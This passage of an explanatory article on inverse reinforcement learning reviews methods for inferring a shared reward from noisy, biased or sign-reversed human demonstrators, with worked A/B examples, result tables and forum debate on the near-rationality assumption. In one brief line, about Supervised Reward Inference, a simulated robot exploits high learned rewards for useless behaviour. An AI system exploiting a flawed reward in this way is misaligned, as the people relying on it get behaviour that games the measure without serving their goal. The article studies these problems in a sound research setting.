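- (θ + ε_i)·Δ_i for the coefficient β_i

The gradient for θ is the ordinary maximum-entropy update, except that noisier people count for less. The gradient for ε_i fits each person's behaviour separately. The gradient for β_i compares the perceived reward the person earned with the amount expected under the model, so β_i rises if they earned more and falls if they earned less.

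### Why the deviations need a penalty

Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true θ maximises the likelihood, and note that it is not the only θ to do so. If the deviations can take any value, every θ maximises it, so the likelihood alone contains no information about θ. Adding a vector to θ and subtracting it from every ε_i leaves all the products unchanged, so the deviations can make up for any shared reward, including the true one with its sign reversed.

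Beliaev and Pedarsani point out that this freedom lets the learner set the shared reward to zero and give each person an unrelated reward. They therefore penalize the squared size of each deviation, on the assumption that everyone's perceived reward is close to the shared one.

The penalty doesn't fix the scale of θ and the deviations, because halving them all while doubling every β_i leaves the behaviour unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter. Unless the designer fixes the scale, it depends on where training starts and when it stops.

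### How well IRLEED works

In the largest test, Beliaev and Pedarsani simulated five demonstrators at a time in small grid worlds. They tested 121 combinations of noise and bias, with 40 trajectories from each demonstrator and 100 random seeds. IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average than those of a maximum-entropy learner that pooled the demonstrators' data. The advantage was largest when the demonstrators were strongly biased but consistent, which makes sense because more data averages out noise but not bias.

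They then simulated groups of three demonstrators in Cartpole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Lunar Lander. The table shows the returns of learners that could practise in the game, as multiples of the best demonstrator's return.

| Game and demonstrators | Average demonstrator | IQ-Learn (pooled) | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, noisy and biased | 0.58 | 0.97 | 1.55 |
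| Cartpole, biased only | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Lunar Lander, noisy and biased | 0.46 | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| Lunar Lander, biased only | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1.30 |

IRLEED did better than the best demonstrator in all four settings. When the demonstrators were neither noisy nor biased, it did about as well as IQ-Learn. Beliaev and Pedarsani also compared it with ILEED, an earlier method that estimates demonstrators' expertise but does not account for bias or the consequences of actions. When both methods learned from the demonstrations alone, ILEED scored 0.84 on the noisy and biased Lunar Lander data and IRLEED scored 1.34.

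The only human data came from two Atari games, Space Invaders and Qbert. Beliaev and Pedarsani combined recordings of skilled players with demonstrations from a trained program. On this combined data, IRLEED scored 910 in Space Invaders and 9,336 in Qbert, compared with 755 and 8,182 for IQ-Learn. The players had higher scores than the program, but their recordings used different colours and a different frame rate, and every method did badly with those recordings alone. The experiment therefore shows that IRLEED can cope with mismatched recordings, but it provides little evidence about human error.

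In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop. The learner received one trajectory from each of three policies, with returns of 3,457, 2,121 and 216. IRLEED did better than IQ-Learn on this mixture, but not as well as a learner given only the best trajectory.

Beliaev and Pedarsani do not guarantee that IRLEED recovers a better reward than ordinary IRL, and they examined the recovered rewards only in the grid worlds. They simulated only coefficients of zero or more there, so no demonstrator favored worse actions over better ones.

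### What IRLEED does with a reversed demonstrator

Suppose again that A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, and that Ben, with β = -2, chooses A 12% of the time. If the learner already has the right shared reward from other people, IRLEED can respond to Ben in two ways.

IRLEED can discard Ben's data. If his deviation is zero and β_i is 1, the model gives him a 73% chance of choosing A. The gradient for β_i is 0.12 - 0.73 = -0.61, so the coefficient falls. At zero, the model gives him a 50% chance and the gradient is still -0.38, but β_i can't go any lower. Ben's weight in the update of θ is then zero, so IRLEED learns nothing from his choices. A method with signed coefficients would flip them and learn from them.

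IRLEED can instead fit Ben's choices with a deviation. If β_i stays at 2, ε_i falls to -2, which is -2θ. Ben's perceived reward for A is then 1 - 2 = -1, and the model predicts his 12% exactly. This reproduces a reversal without a negative coefficient, by treating Ben as someone who believes A is worse than B.

The penalty on deviations influences whether the learner imitates Ben or discards his choices. A model with β_i = 0 has a log-likelihood that is lower than the exact model's by an average of 0.33 per choice. Imitating him requires a deviation larger than 1 in size, since any smaller one leaves A looking better than B. The deviation need not be much larger than 1 if β_i is high. At β_i = 20, a deviation of -1.1 is enough, as 20 × (1 - 1.1) = -2. If the penalty is w times the squared deviation for each choice, and β_i can grow freely, imitation gives the lower total loss when w is below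 about 0.33, and discarding gives the lower loss when w is above it. Beliaev and Pedarsani's neural-network settings keep deviations small by multiplying the output of each deviation network by 0.01 and training it at a tenth of the main network's learning rate, so a reversed demonstrator would probably end up near β_i = 0.

Neither response prevents the shared reward from having the wrong sign when most demonstrators are reversed. With a weak penalty and every β_i fixed at 2, the total squared deviation is smallest when θ is the average of the perceived rewards. Three aligned demonstrators and one reversed demonstrator give θ = (1 + 1 + 1 - 1)/4 = 0.5, but one aligned and three reversed give θ = -0.5.

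The grid-world version of IRLEED is no safer, because it fits θ to all the demonstrators' data before it adjusts the deviations and coefficients. If three of four demonstrators are reversed and every β_i starts at 1, this first fit gives θ = -0.80. The next updates raise the coefficients of the three reversed demonstrators and lower that of the aligned one. If the deviations stay small, the learner eventually discards the aligned demonstrator's data.

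### A mixture of good and bad behaviour

A newer method, *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), has a similar limit on expertise and a similar ambiguity. It treats each person's data as a mixture of the same two policies, one optimal and one suboptimal. A person's expertise α_i is the share of their data from the optimal policy, so it lies between 0 and 1.

The method trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each action. An action that skilled demonstrators produce more often than unskilled ones probably came from the optimal policy. The learner uses the probability that it did to update its estimate of each demonstrator's expertise, then repeats the process. Finally, it trains an agent to choose actions that score highly.

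Suppose the two policies are "always A" and "always B". If A is optimal, Ana, who chooses it 88% of the time, has an expertise of 0.88 and Ben has 0.12. If B is optimal, the two numbers swap, but the data stay the same. This is another form of joint sign reversal. Pan and colleagues need at least one answer from an expert to decide which policy is optimal.

With this help, the method can work even when optimal behaviour is rare. In one set of tests, only 5 to 15% of each demonstrator's data was optimal, and the method still did about as well as methods trained on the optimal part alone. But it assumes that everyone's bad behaviour comes from the same policy, which would not be true if one person drove too fast and another too slowly.

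### Turning a limit into constraints on the reward

Feasible-set methods need only a number ξ (xi) for each demonstrator, the most that person's return can fall below the best possible return. They don't need a formula for how people make mistakes. The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the person stays within this limit. If several people share a goal, the learner keeps the reward functions that are feasible for all of them.

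These conditions are linear. Let d be the share of time that a policy spends on each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's return, up to a constant factor, is then r·d, the sum of the rewards weighted by those shares. A demonstrator with shares d is within the limit if

r·d′ - r·d ≤ ξ for the shares d′ of every other policy.

Each of these inequalities puts a flat boundary on the set of possible rewards. There are far too many policies to list, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* shows that one extra unknown per state can replace the list. For a grid with 400 squares and five actions, the problem is then a linear program with 2,400 unknowns, which standard software solves easily.

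### When one expert is optimal

The simplest version assumes the learner knows that one demonstrator is optimal. *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti et al., 2024) studies this case and gives the example of a racing team that wants to learn what its professional drivers are aiming for, and also has data from test drivers and promising young drivers.

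Suppose two options, A and B, each have a reward between 0 and 1. The optimal expert always chooses A, so A's reward must be at least as high as B's. This rules out half of all possible pairs of rewards. A second person always chooses B and is known to get at most 0.5 less reward than the expert. A can therefore be better than B by at most 0.5, which rules out a quarter of the remaining pairs.

For longer tasks, Poiani and colleagues assign a loss to each action that the optimal expert avoids. The loss is the return given up by taking that action once and then acting optimally. Their main theorem states that a reward is feasible when, from every starting state, each suboptimal expert's expected total loss stays within that expert's limit. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the loss from an avoided action could be as much as 10. If a suboptimal expert with a limit of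 2 always takes that action, the loss can be no more than 2.

A suboptimal expert is therefore most informative when they act very differently from the optimal expert but perform nearly as well. An expert who acts identically to the optimal one, or whose limit is 10 or more, adds no information.

Poiani and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a forest-management problem that has 10 states and two actions. They used policies from the early rounds of a planning algorithm as the suboptimal experts. The limits on these experts' suboptimality reduced the largest possible loss from many actions to well below 10. However, the researchers calculated the limits from the true reward, which a real learner would not have.

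Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the smaller feasible set takes at least as much data as estimating the set with one expert, and can take much more if the suboptimal experts rarely take some actions.

These methods all take the direction of the reward from the optimal expert. A reversed second demonstrator can't change the conclusion that A is at least as good as B. But if the expert the learner trusts as optimal is a consistent minimiser, the learner will get the direction wrong, and the limits on the other experts will only describe the size of the error.

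### When nobody is optimal

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* removes the trusted expert and keeps only the limits on how wrong a demonstrator can be. It assumes that these limits don't exclude the true reward. It also requires rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1, so that a limit of 0.1 means the same thing under every reward.

In the A/B example, only the gap g between the rewards of A and B matters. It can be anywhere from -1 to 1, and its true value is 1. Ana chooses A 88% of the time, so she falls short of the best possible expected reward by 0.12, which is her honest limit. If B were better instead, she would fall short by 88% of the difference, so B can be better by at most 0.14. Her limit therefore allows every gap from -0.14 to 1.

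Each new demonstrator either shrinks the feasible set or leaves it unchanged. The set shrinks exactly when some reward still in it implies that the new demonstrator loses more than their limit allows. The paper also gives a simpler test based on coverage. For example, if earlier demonstrators have used ten state-action pairs and a new one spends 30% of their time on other pairs, a limit below 0.3/10 = 0.03 guarantees that the set shrinks.

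Two further theorems concern the learner's error, measured as the most that the truly optimal policy could lose under any reward left in the set. In Ana's case, this is 0.14.

One theorem applies when a demonstrator, or a mixture of demonstrators, is nearly optimal. The error is then at most the demonstrator's limit plus the total difference between the demonstrator's time shares and the optimal policy's. For Ana, this gives a correct but cautious bound of 0.12 + 0.24 = 0.36.

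The other theorem doesn't require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal, but for every seriously wrong reward, at least one demonstrator must exceed their limit if that reward is assumed to be correct. This requirement can be met when people are good at different things. Someone who knows only one shortcut can help rule out rewards under which that shortcut is a bad choice, and twenty people who each know a different shortcut can cover all twenty. The proof also requires nearly exact limits, because a loose limit can fail to rule out wrong rewards.

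### Where fitting and ranking fail

The same paper proves that two standard methods can keep a large error even when the limits contain enough information to make the error as small as desired.

The proof for maximum-entropy IRL uses two options and gives each demonstrator a fixed positive β. Suppose one person chooses A 99% of the time, with a limit of 0.01, and two people always choose B, with a limit of 1. If β = 1 for everyone, A makes up 33% of the pooled choices, so maximum-entropy IRL estimates that B is better by 0.71. In the feasible set, B can be better by only 0.01, because the limit of 0.01 restricts the set and the limit of 1 doesn't. Lowering β for the bad demonstrators doesn't fix the maximum-entropy estimate, because enough of them can outweigh the good one at any positive value.

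The two people who always choose B behave just like demonstrators with a coefficient of minus infinity. The feasible set can therefore still be correct when most demonstrators act against their own goals, but only because the limits already specify which demonstrators to trust.

The ranking example has three options. One person takes the best option, two almost always take the second, and one takes the third. The training data contain only three comparisons, each ranking one of the first three people above the last. Since two of these comparisons favour the second option, a method based on T-REX, which learns rewards from ranked demonstrations, gives all the reward to that option. Adding the missing comparison between the best option and the second would restore most of the reward to the best one.

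### Choosing one reward from the set

The learner needs a single reward to act on, but the feasible set always includes a useless one that gives every outcome the same value, because every policy is optimal under it. The paper therefore picks the feasible reward under which the average demonstrator outperforms a baseline policy by the most. The baseline should be much worse than the demonstrators, and the learner can use random behaviour if there is no natural choice.

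The researchers tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, each of which carries the agent from one square to another. In one case, the first demonstrator knew how to use one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to an expert who knew all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single, different portal. The table shows the average error over 20 random maps, measured by how much the optimal policy would lose under the recovered reward.

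| Demonstrators | Feasible set, 1 demonstrator | Feasible set, 20 | Maximum entropy, 1 | Maximum entropy, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second row is more impressive because no demonstrator there was close to optimal. The maximum-entropy learner hardly improved, since most of its data for any portal came from people who didn't know how to use that portal.

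The other experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "multiply". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the other tools' names. The researchers checked how often the trained model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. The feasible-set method did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

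Part of this advantage may come from the baseline, which consisted of answers with "unknown" in place of every tool. The feasible-set learner had information that these answers were bad, and the maximum-entropy learner did not. Neither experiment included demonstrators who worked against the goal; they all either did the right thing or missed an opportunity.

### A reversed demonstrator with an honest limit

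Ben, another demonstrator, chooses A 12% of the time. He falls short by 0.88, so an accurate limit on his shortfall is 0.88. If the gap is positive, he loses 88% of it, which is never more than 0.88. If the gap is negative, he loses 12% of its size, so his limit doesn't rule out any gap, positive or negative.

If the learner sets a tighter limit on how wrong the demonstrator can be, it excludes the wrong rewards. With a limit of 0.12, A can be better than B by at most 0.14, while B can be better than A by any amount.

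| What the learner assumes | Gaps that remain (true gap: 1) |
|---|---|
| Ana falls short by at most 0.12 | -0.14 to 1 |
| Ben falls short by at most 0.88 | -1 to 1 |
| Ben falls short by at most 0.12 | -1 to 0.14 |
| Both fall short by at most 0.12 | -0.14 to 0.14 |
| Ben falls short by at least 0.5 | 0.57 to 1 |

An upper limit on how wrong a demonstrator can be rules out rewards under which the demonstrator does too badly. Ben does well under the reward he appears to be pursuing, so any limit loose enough to allow the true reward also allows that one.

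The rule for choosing one reward can make matters worse. If Ana is the only aligned demonstrator and three people behave like Ben, correct limits leave gaps from -0.14 to 1. The demonstrators choose A 31% of the time on average, while a random baseline chooses it 50% of the time. The reward that most favours the demonstrators over the baseline therefore has a gap of -0.14, and the learner picks B. This happens even though every limit is correct, because the rule assumes that people do better than chance on average.

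A lower limit has the opposite effect. If the learner knows that Ben falls short by at least 0.5, then A must be better by at least 0.57, and the learner can infer the direction from his data alone. Poiani and colleagues show that their theorem also works with lower limits, and that very bad experts are then the most useful. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) combines upper and lower limits, so that each demonstrator's shortfall lies in a known range. But someone who knows that Ben does badly by the true reward already knows something about its direction.

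Upper limits alone never empty the feasible set, because the reward that treats everything equally always remains, but stronger claims can. Suppose the learner gives Ben the mistaken limit of 0.12 and also learns that Ana does better than him by at least 0.5. The limit requires a gap of at most 0.14 and the comparison requires one of at least 0.66, so no reward fits. Poiani and colleagues describe another case, in which the learner knows exactly how far a suboptimal expert falls short, and the shortfall is the same from every state. If that expert acts like the optimal one in even a single state, no reward can satisfy the condition.

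If the set is empty, the designer at least knows that something is wrong. Lazzati and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how far each reward falls outside the range, because without further assumptions no algorithm can learn the feasible set efficiently when there are very many states. With such a measure, a slightly inaccurate limit would also do less harm, but it wouldn't help with Ben's mistaken limit of 0.12. The true reward gives him a shortfall of 0.88, which exceeds the limit by 0.76, while the reversed reward satisfies it.

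### Where the limits could come from

Poiani and colleagues give three formulas for a limit that holds for any reward. In one row of the table, D is the largest total difference in probabilities between the two environments, and in the other it is the largest total difference in probabilities between the two people's policies. The examples use a discount factor γ of 0.9, so a limit of 10 or more is useless.

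| How the suboptimal expert differs | Limit | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lower discount factor γ′ | 2(γ - γ′) / ((1 - γ)(1 - γ′)) | γ′ = 0.89 gives 1.8, γ′ = 0.8 gives 10 |
| Different results of actions | 2γD / (1 - γ)² | D = 0.01 gives 1.8, D = 0.1 gives 18 |
| Slightly different policy | D / (1 - γ) | D = 0.1 gives 1, D = 2 gives 20 |

These limits are useful only for small differences. The formulas for discount factors and for the results of actions also assume that the demonstrator maximises the true reward under slightly different conditions, which a reversed demonstrator does not do. The formula for similar policies does not assume this, but D = 2 for any two people who always choose different actions in some state, so the formula gives no useful limit for a consistent minimiser who disagrees with the expert.

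When nobody knows the limits, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* suggests tuning them. The designer starts with loose limits and gradually tightens them, while watching how well the learnt reward performs and whether the demonstrators still satisfy the constraints. The paper lists the need for limits as a weakness and calls for better ways to choose them. In its grid experiments, every demonstrator had the same limit of 0.1, regardless of how many portals they knew.

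Tuning would not reveal that Ben is reversed. Lowering the limit from 0.88 to 0.5 excludes every gap above 0.57, including the true one, but keeps all the rewards that favour B. The constraints still have solutions, so the designer gets no warning. Testing how well the learnt reward performs could expose the error, but only on tasks where the designer already knows which behaviour is better.

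## Assumptions and outside evidence that can settle the direction

A designer who knows which behaviour is better on a few tasks can use that knowledge to train a learner as well as test it. When demonstrators share a goal and have enough choices in common, only two explanations of their behaviour remain, so a little outside knowledge can be enough to choose between them.

### Demonstrations labelled as failures

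The outside knowledge may come from someone who watches the demonstrations and labels some as failures. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, point out that people can easily label an attempt at driving as a success or failure, even if nobody can write down a reward function for driving. Non-experts can also produce failures on purpose in a simulator.

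Their method, IRLF, extends maximum-entropy IRL. The learner must still match the average features of the successful demonstrations. Once we eliminate the auxiliary variables, its objective is to maximise

H + (1/2λ) Σ (m_k - f_k)², summing over all features k.

H is the entropy of the policy, m_k is the policy's average for feature k, and f_k is the average in the failed demonstrations. A larger λ makes the failures count for less. Each feature's weight in the reward is the sum of a part fitted to the successes as usual and (m_k - f_k)/λ. If failed trips contain three hard lefts on average and the current policy makes one, the failures add -2/λ to the weight for hard lefts. If the policy also makes three, they add nothing. This matters because a failed trip may have been fine apart from one turn, which the label doesn't identify.

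The second part is enough to find the direction when applied to Ben's choices alone. Ben chooses A 12% of the time, and a learner with no information chooses it 50% of the time, so labelling his choices as failures gives A a positive weight, which marks it as the better option. The weight settles at 0.50 with λ = 1 and at 1.35 with λ = 0.5, so its size depends on the λ the designer chooses.

In simulations of a robot that had to reach a target and avoid a moving obstacle, IRLF learned faster than ordinary maximum-entropy IRL and did better from new starting positions. It did so even when the failed demonstrations also reached the target. Shiarlis and colleagues then used 47 recordings of an expert steering a real robot around people, and 59 simulated failures in which the robot ran into people, followed them or stood too close. Nobody knew the true reward for this task, so they fitted rewards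 to the two sets with ordinary IRL and treated the results as the true rewards, which makes this test weaker evidence than the simulations.

Lee, Choi and Oh label the demonstrator instead of the demonstration in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*. The designer assigns each person a proficiency l between -1 and 1. The method assumes that the rewards two people pursue are correlated by a factor of cos(π|l₁ - l₂|/2). Between an expert at 1 and a second person, this factor is 0.71 if the second person is at 0.5, zero if they are at 0, and -1 if they are at -1, which means they pursue exactly the opposite reward.

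Negative demonstrations helped in some of the tests because they covered places that experts avoid. The tests used a 32-by-32 grid and measured how much less the learnt policy earned than the best one. With 160 demonstrations, the shortfall was 0.12 when 30% were negative and 0.18 for a similar method that used only positive ones. But with 80 demonstrations, half of them negative, the shortfall was 0.43, compared with 0.29 for positive ones alone. At 640 demonstrations, no mixture did better than positive demonstrations alone. Each figure is an average of eight runs, so some variation may be chance.

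Both methods take the direction of the reward from the labels. If someone swaps the two folders of recordings, the learner will imitate the failures and avoid the successes.

### Learning how someone plans from known rewards

A designer who knows what someone wants in a few tasks can use those tasks to learn how the person pursues it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this idea with a neural network as the planner. The network takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Its layers imitate value iteration, a standard algorithm for finding the best policy.

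On tasks where the rewards are known, the learner first adjusts the planner until it turns those rewards into the demonstrator's behaviour. It then freezes the planner and adjusts the unknown rewards until the planner reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour on the remaining tasks.

If a single number, β, describes the planner, knowing the rewards in one choice can settle which option is better in another. Suppose Ben can take £1 or nothing, and takes the £1 only 12% of the time, which gives log-odds of -2. If £1 is worth 1 to him, his β is -2. He also chooses A over B 12% of the time, so the log-odds are again -2. Dividing by β gives a reward gap of 1, so A is better.

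The method depends on knowing the rewards in the first set of tasks. In an interview with Rohin Shah, Filan (2020) suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets are exactly twice as good as one if only the chance of winning matters. This would determine both the size and direction of the reward, provided that people want to win.

The planner must also be the same in both sets of tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. If Ben took the £1 88% of the time but read the rating scale for A and B backwards, the learner would estimate his β as 2 and infer that B is better.

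### Starting from a near-optimal planner

Shah and colleagues' second method needs no known rewards. It trains the planner to imitate simulated optimal agents, then uses that planner to infer initial rewards from the demonstrations. Finally, it adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations better. Shah and colleagues hope the planner will learn the demonstrator's biases without moving so far from optimal that it starts to minimise reward.

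They tested both methods on random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. The six basic demonstrators were an optimal one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic one, one that overestimated how reliably its moves would work, and one that underestimated it. Six more were noisy versions of these. Each test used 8,000 demonstrations, and the first method was given the rewards for 7,000 of them. The table shows the reward an optimal planner earned using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over ten runs.

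| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Known rewards | Near-optimal start | No such start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 2.6 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 2.6 |
| Optimal, with noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 2.6 |
| Naive, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 2.6 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 2.6 |

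Known rewards helped only slightly. Each method did better with six of the twelve demonstrators, and the first method had a higher average because it led by more than 20 points with the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. Shah told Filan that the small difference was a surprise, since known rewards had seemed a much better way to learn the biases.

Both methods also lost accuracy because the neural network only approximates planning. With an exact planner, Shah and colleagues recovered 98.1% of the available reward from the optimal demonstrator, about ten points more than with either method. They concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

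The last column shows that the starting point is essential, but it is weaker evidence of sign reversal than it seems. If some runs had found the true rewards and others the exact opposite, scores would have varied widely. But the average score was the same for all twelve demonstrators, with a reported uncertainty of only 3.7 points for each. The learner seems to have produced arbitrary rewards that had little to do with the demonstrator. Shah described the result to Filan as "basically" nonsense.

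In the one-number planner, the starting point can determine the sign. Suppose the learner starts with β = 2 and Ana chooses A 88% of the time. The learner then infers that A is better by 1. To reach the opposite explanation gradually, β would have to pass through zero, where the model predicts that Ana chooses A 50% of the time and the log-likelihood is 0.33 lower per choice. Gradient descent with small steps won't cross that barrier. For Ben, the same starting point leads to a gap of -1, and the same barrier keeps the learner there.

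Filan asked why the researchers hadn't instead penalised planners for differing from the optimal one, since the influence of a starting point depends on details such as the step size and the length of training. Shah said that the starting point was the first approach that came to mind, and that a penalty seemed better. In the A/B example, both explanations fit equally well, so even a tiny penalty on the distance between β and 2 would favour a positive β, including for Ben.

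### Predicting rewards without a planner

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) also uses tasks with known rewards, but its learner (SRI) learns to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling how people plan.

Each task's training data consist of demonstrations and a set of states labelled with their rewards. One network compresses the demonstrations into a list of numbers that describes the task. Another uses this list to predict the reward of a given state, and training reduces the squared error of these predictions. The labelled states needn't appear in the demonstrations, and it is often better if they don't, because they should cover the places a machine might visit when it optimises the learnt reward.

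Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the learner's prediction approaches the average of the possible rewards, weighted by how probable each is given the behaviour. Optimising that average is the best the learner can do with the information it has. Suppose nine in ten training demonstrators have β = 2 and one in ten has β = -2, and that A is better by 1 in half the tasks and B is better by 1 in the other half. When a new person chooses A 88% of the time, A is better with 90% probability, so the learner predicts a gap of 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8. A machine using this prediction picks A, which is wrong for one in ten such people. If every training demonstrator had β = -2, the learner would have predicted -1 and correctly picked B.

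The researchers tested SRI on a simulated robot arm. In some demonstrations, the arm reached for a point displaced from the goal, at the extreme the goal's mirror image on the other side of a fixed centre. SRI still learned near-optimal behaviour when each goal led to a different wrong point. If the arm always reached for the centre, an observer could learn nothing from its movements about where the goal lay on the table, just as an observer can learn nothing about A and B from choices at β = 0.

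Mirrored demonstrations are easier to correct than those of a true minimiser. A true minimiser, who wants to reach the goal but always does the worst thing, would go to the corner of a rectangular table farthest from the goal. That corner is the same for every goal in the same quarter of the table, so SRI could learn only which quarter the goal was in.

In a harder test, the arm started at a random position and drew a circle around the mirrored goal. The score was 1 for staying at the goal and 0 for getting no closer than the starting distance.

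| Training data | Reaching | Picking up and placing |
|---|---|---|
| 80 tasks, 100 labelled states each | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 320 tasks, 1,000 labelled states each | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labelled states each | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| True reward | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Three standard methods that try to imitate the demonstrations scored zero or below. SRI also learned to pick up and place an object, scoring 0.82, from demonstrations in which the arm gestured towards the goal but never touched the object. On Shah and colleagues' grids, a version of SRI came close to the maximum and did at least as well as their known-rewards method with every demonstrator.

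These results required a lot of labelled data, and the labels came from simulators whose rewards the researchers already knew. When the labelled states didn't cover everywhere the robot could go, SRI sometimes gave high rewards to useless behaviour, and the robot exploited them. The guarantee also requires new demonstrators to behave like those in the training data. If the share of reversed demonstrators rose from 10% to 60%, the learner would still predict a gap of 0.8 for someone who chose A 88% of the time, but it would now be wrong more than half the time.

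### Is "nearly rational" a natural place to start?

Most designers have no such dataset and have to assume that people are roughly rational. But every nearly rational planner has a nearly anti-rational opposite that explains the same behaviour, so the assumption needs support from something other than that behaviour.

In the comments on Armstrong's forum essay, a reader argued that this is no great obstacle because there are plenty of natural assumptions to choose from. Armstrong replied that nobody had defined these assumptions in nearly enough detail to make IRL work, and he suspected they would look trickier once someone tried. He said he was looking for a way around his own impossibility result, not rejecting IRL. Another participant asked how a designer would know that the assumptions were always correct, and when there were enough of them.

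The reader was not persuaded, because Armstrong had shown only that a preference for simplicity doesn't work. The reader said that concluding from this that the problem is very hard is like trying zero in an equation, seeing it fail, and deciding that the equation must be very hard to solve.

The reader then proposed a way to score each pair of planner and reward. A pair would gain points if the planner predicted what people do, and further points if the reward was high for actions people take and low for actions they avoid. It would lose points for complexity. The second rule settles the sign because it gives more points to a reward that ranks A higher for Ana and B higher for Ben. This rule is another version of the assumption that people are nearly rational, and it gives the wrong answer for Ben.

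Shah and colleagues' experiments offer some support for inferring rewards on the assumption that demonstrators are trying to reach their goals. Their learner, which started with a near-optimal model of the demonstrator, recovered between 76% and 92% of the available reward from each of twelve demonstrators without a list of their biases. But all twelve were trying to reach their goals, so the experiments show that the assumption works when it is true, without testing whether it is true of people.

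One reader observed that humans usually predict each other's values well enough for markets and relationships to work. Another answered that this holds mainly among similar people. Correctly predicting someone's actions also doesn't settle the direction, because a reversed reward with a reversed planner predicts the same actions. If we expect a friend to order coffee and they do, the order fits both a friend who wants coffee and one who wants to avoid it but acts against that goal.

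Another reader thought this was a question for biology. If flipping the switch in Armstrong's two-button example lowers the agent's evolutionary fitness, the switch has probably damaged the agent, and its earlier behaviour is a better guide to what it wants. Fitness does provide a way to settle the direction that is independent of the agent's behaviour. However, people who use contraception knowingly choose something that can lower their fitness, and few would call that a mistake.

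The assumption is easier to defend for simple tasks. Almost everyone who pulls their hand away from a hot pan is avoiding pain, and few people would seriously suggest that they wanted a burn and failed to get it. But a designer who extends the assumption to decisions about pensions or medical treatment is again assuming that people plan the same way across tasks.

By 2020, Shah had moved towards simpler models. In the interview with Filan, Shah said that a model of human behaviour mainly needs to give every action a decent probability and to give better actions higher probabilities. The second requirement is the assumption that β is positive. Shah also expected that a future AI assistant would learn what people want mostly through means such as reading, surveys and checking its plans with them, and that inference from demonstrations would contribute much less than a fifth.

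### One anchor for everyone who shares a goal

An anchor is one piece of outside knowledge that fixes a sign. It can be knowing that a particular demonstrator is aligned, or knowing which of two outcomes is better.

Suppose again that Ana chooses A 88% of the time, Ben chooses it 12% of the time, and they share a goal. If we know either that Ana is aligned or that A is better, we can infer the other, and also that Ben is reversed. One such fact is also enough for a hundred people if the comparisons link them all.

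The anchor can be about a different feature from the one the designer wants to learn about. In the café example, Ana's estimated vector was -2 for price, -4 for distance and 6 for strength, and Ben's was -0.5 times that. Suppose the designer knows only that people would rather pay less for the same coffee. The shared weight on price must then be negative, so Ana's coefficient is positive and Ben's is negative. Both therefore want strong coffee and a short walk, although Ben's choices suggest the opposite. The five known pairs that corrected Chen and colleagues' crowd ranking when most of the crowd was reversed worked in a similar way.

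Now suppose the anchor is wrong 10% of the time. If the learner initially considers the two directions equally likely, and the demonstrations don't favour either, the anchor makes the odds 9 to 1 for the direction it supports. Further demonstrations don't change those odds.

The 10% risk applies to the whole result at once. If a machine makes 1,000 choices between options like A and B, it has a 90% chance of getting the direction right every time and a 10% chance of getting it wrong every time. That averages 100 mistakes, the same as if each choice had an independent 10% risk, but with independent risks the machine would almost never make more than 140.

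When annotators are linked, the signs of their coefficients are therefore all right or all wrong together. In the earlier chain of ten annotators who never judged the same pair, each coefficient can change sign separately, so the designer would need ten anchors. If each anchor is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, there is only a 35% chance that all ten are right. If all ten annotators were linked, a single anchor would give a 90% chance of getting every sign right and a 10% chance of getting every sign wrong.

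A second independent anchor can reveal a possible error. Two anchors that are each right 90% of the time agree 82% of the time, and when they agree they are right 98.8% of the time. When they disagree, the two directions are equally likely again, so the designer knows to look for more evidence. With three or more anchors, the learner can follow the majority.

Anchors often share a source of error, which makes each additional anchor less useful. The last column of the table assumes that each anchor is still wrong 10% of the time, but half of this risk comes from a common cause that makes all of them wrong together.

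| Number of anchors | Risk of complete reversal, independent errors | Risk with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |

If a common cause can make all the anchors wrong together, adding more anchors can't bring the risk below 5%. The assumption that a majority is reliable has the same weakness, as the earlier example of the form with mislabelled buttons shows. Five trusted annotators who all fill in that form provide little more evidence than one. A fact about prices, or a task in which people choose between real sums of money, would help more than extra annotators because the form can't affect it.
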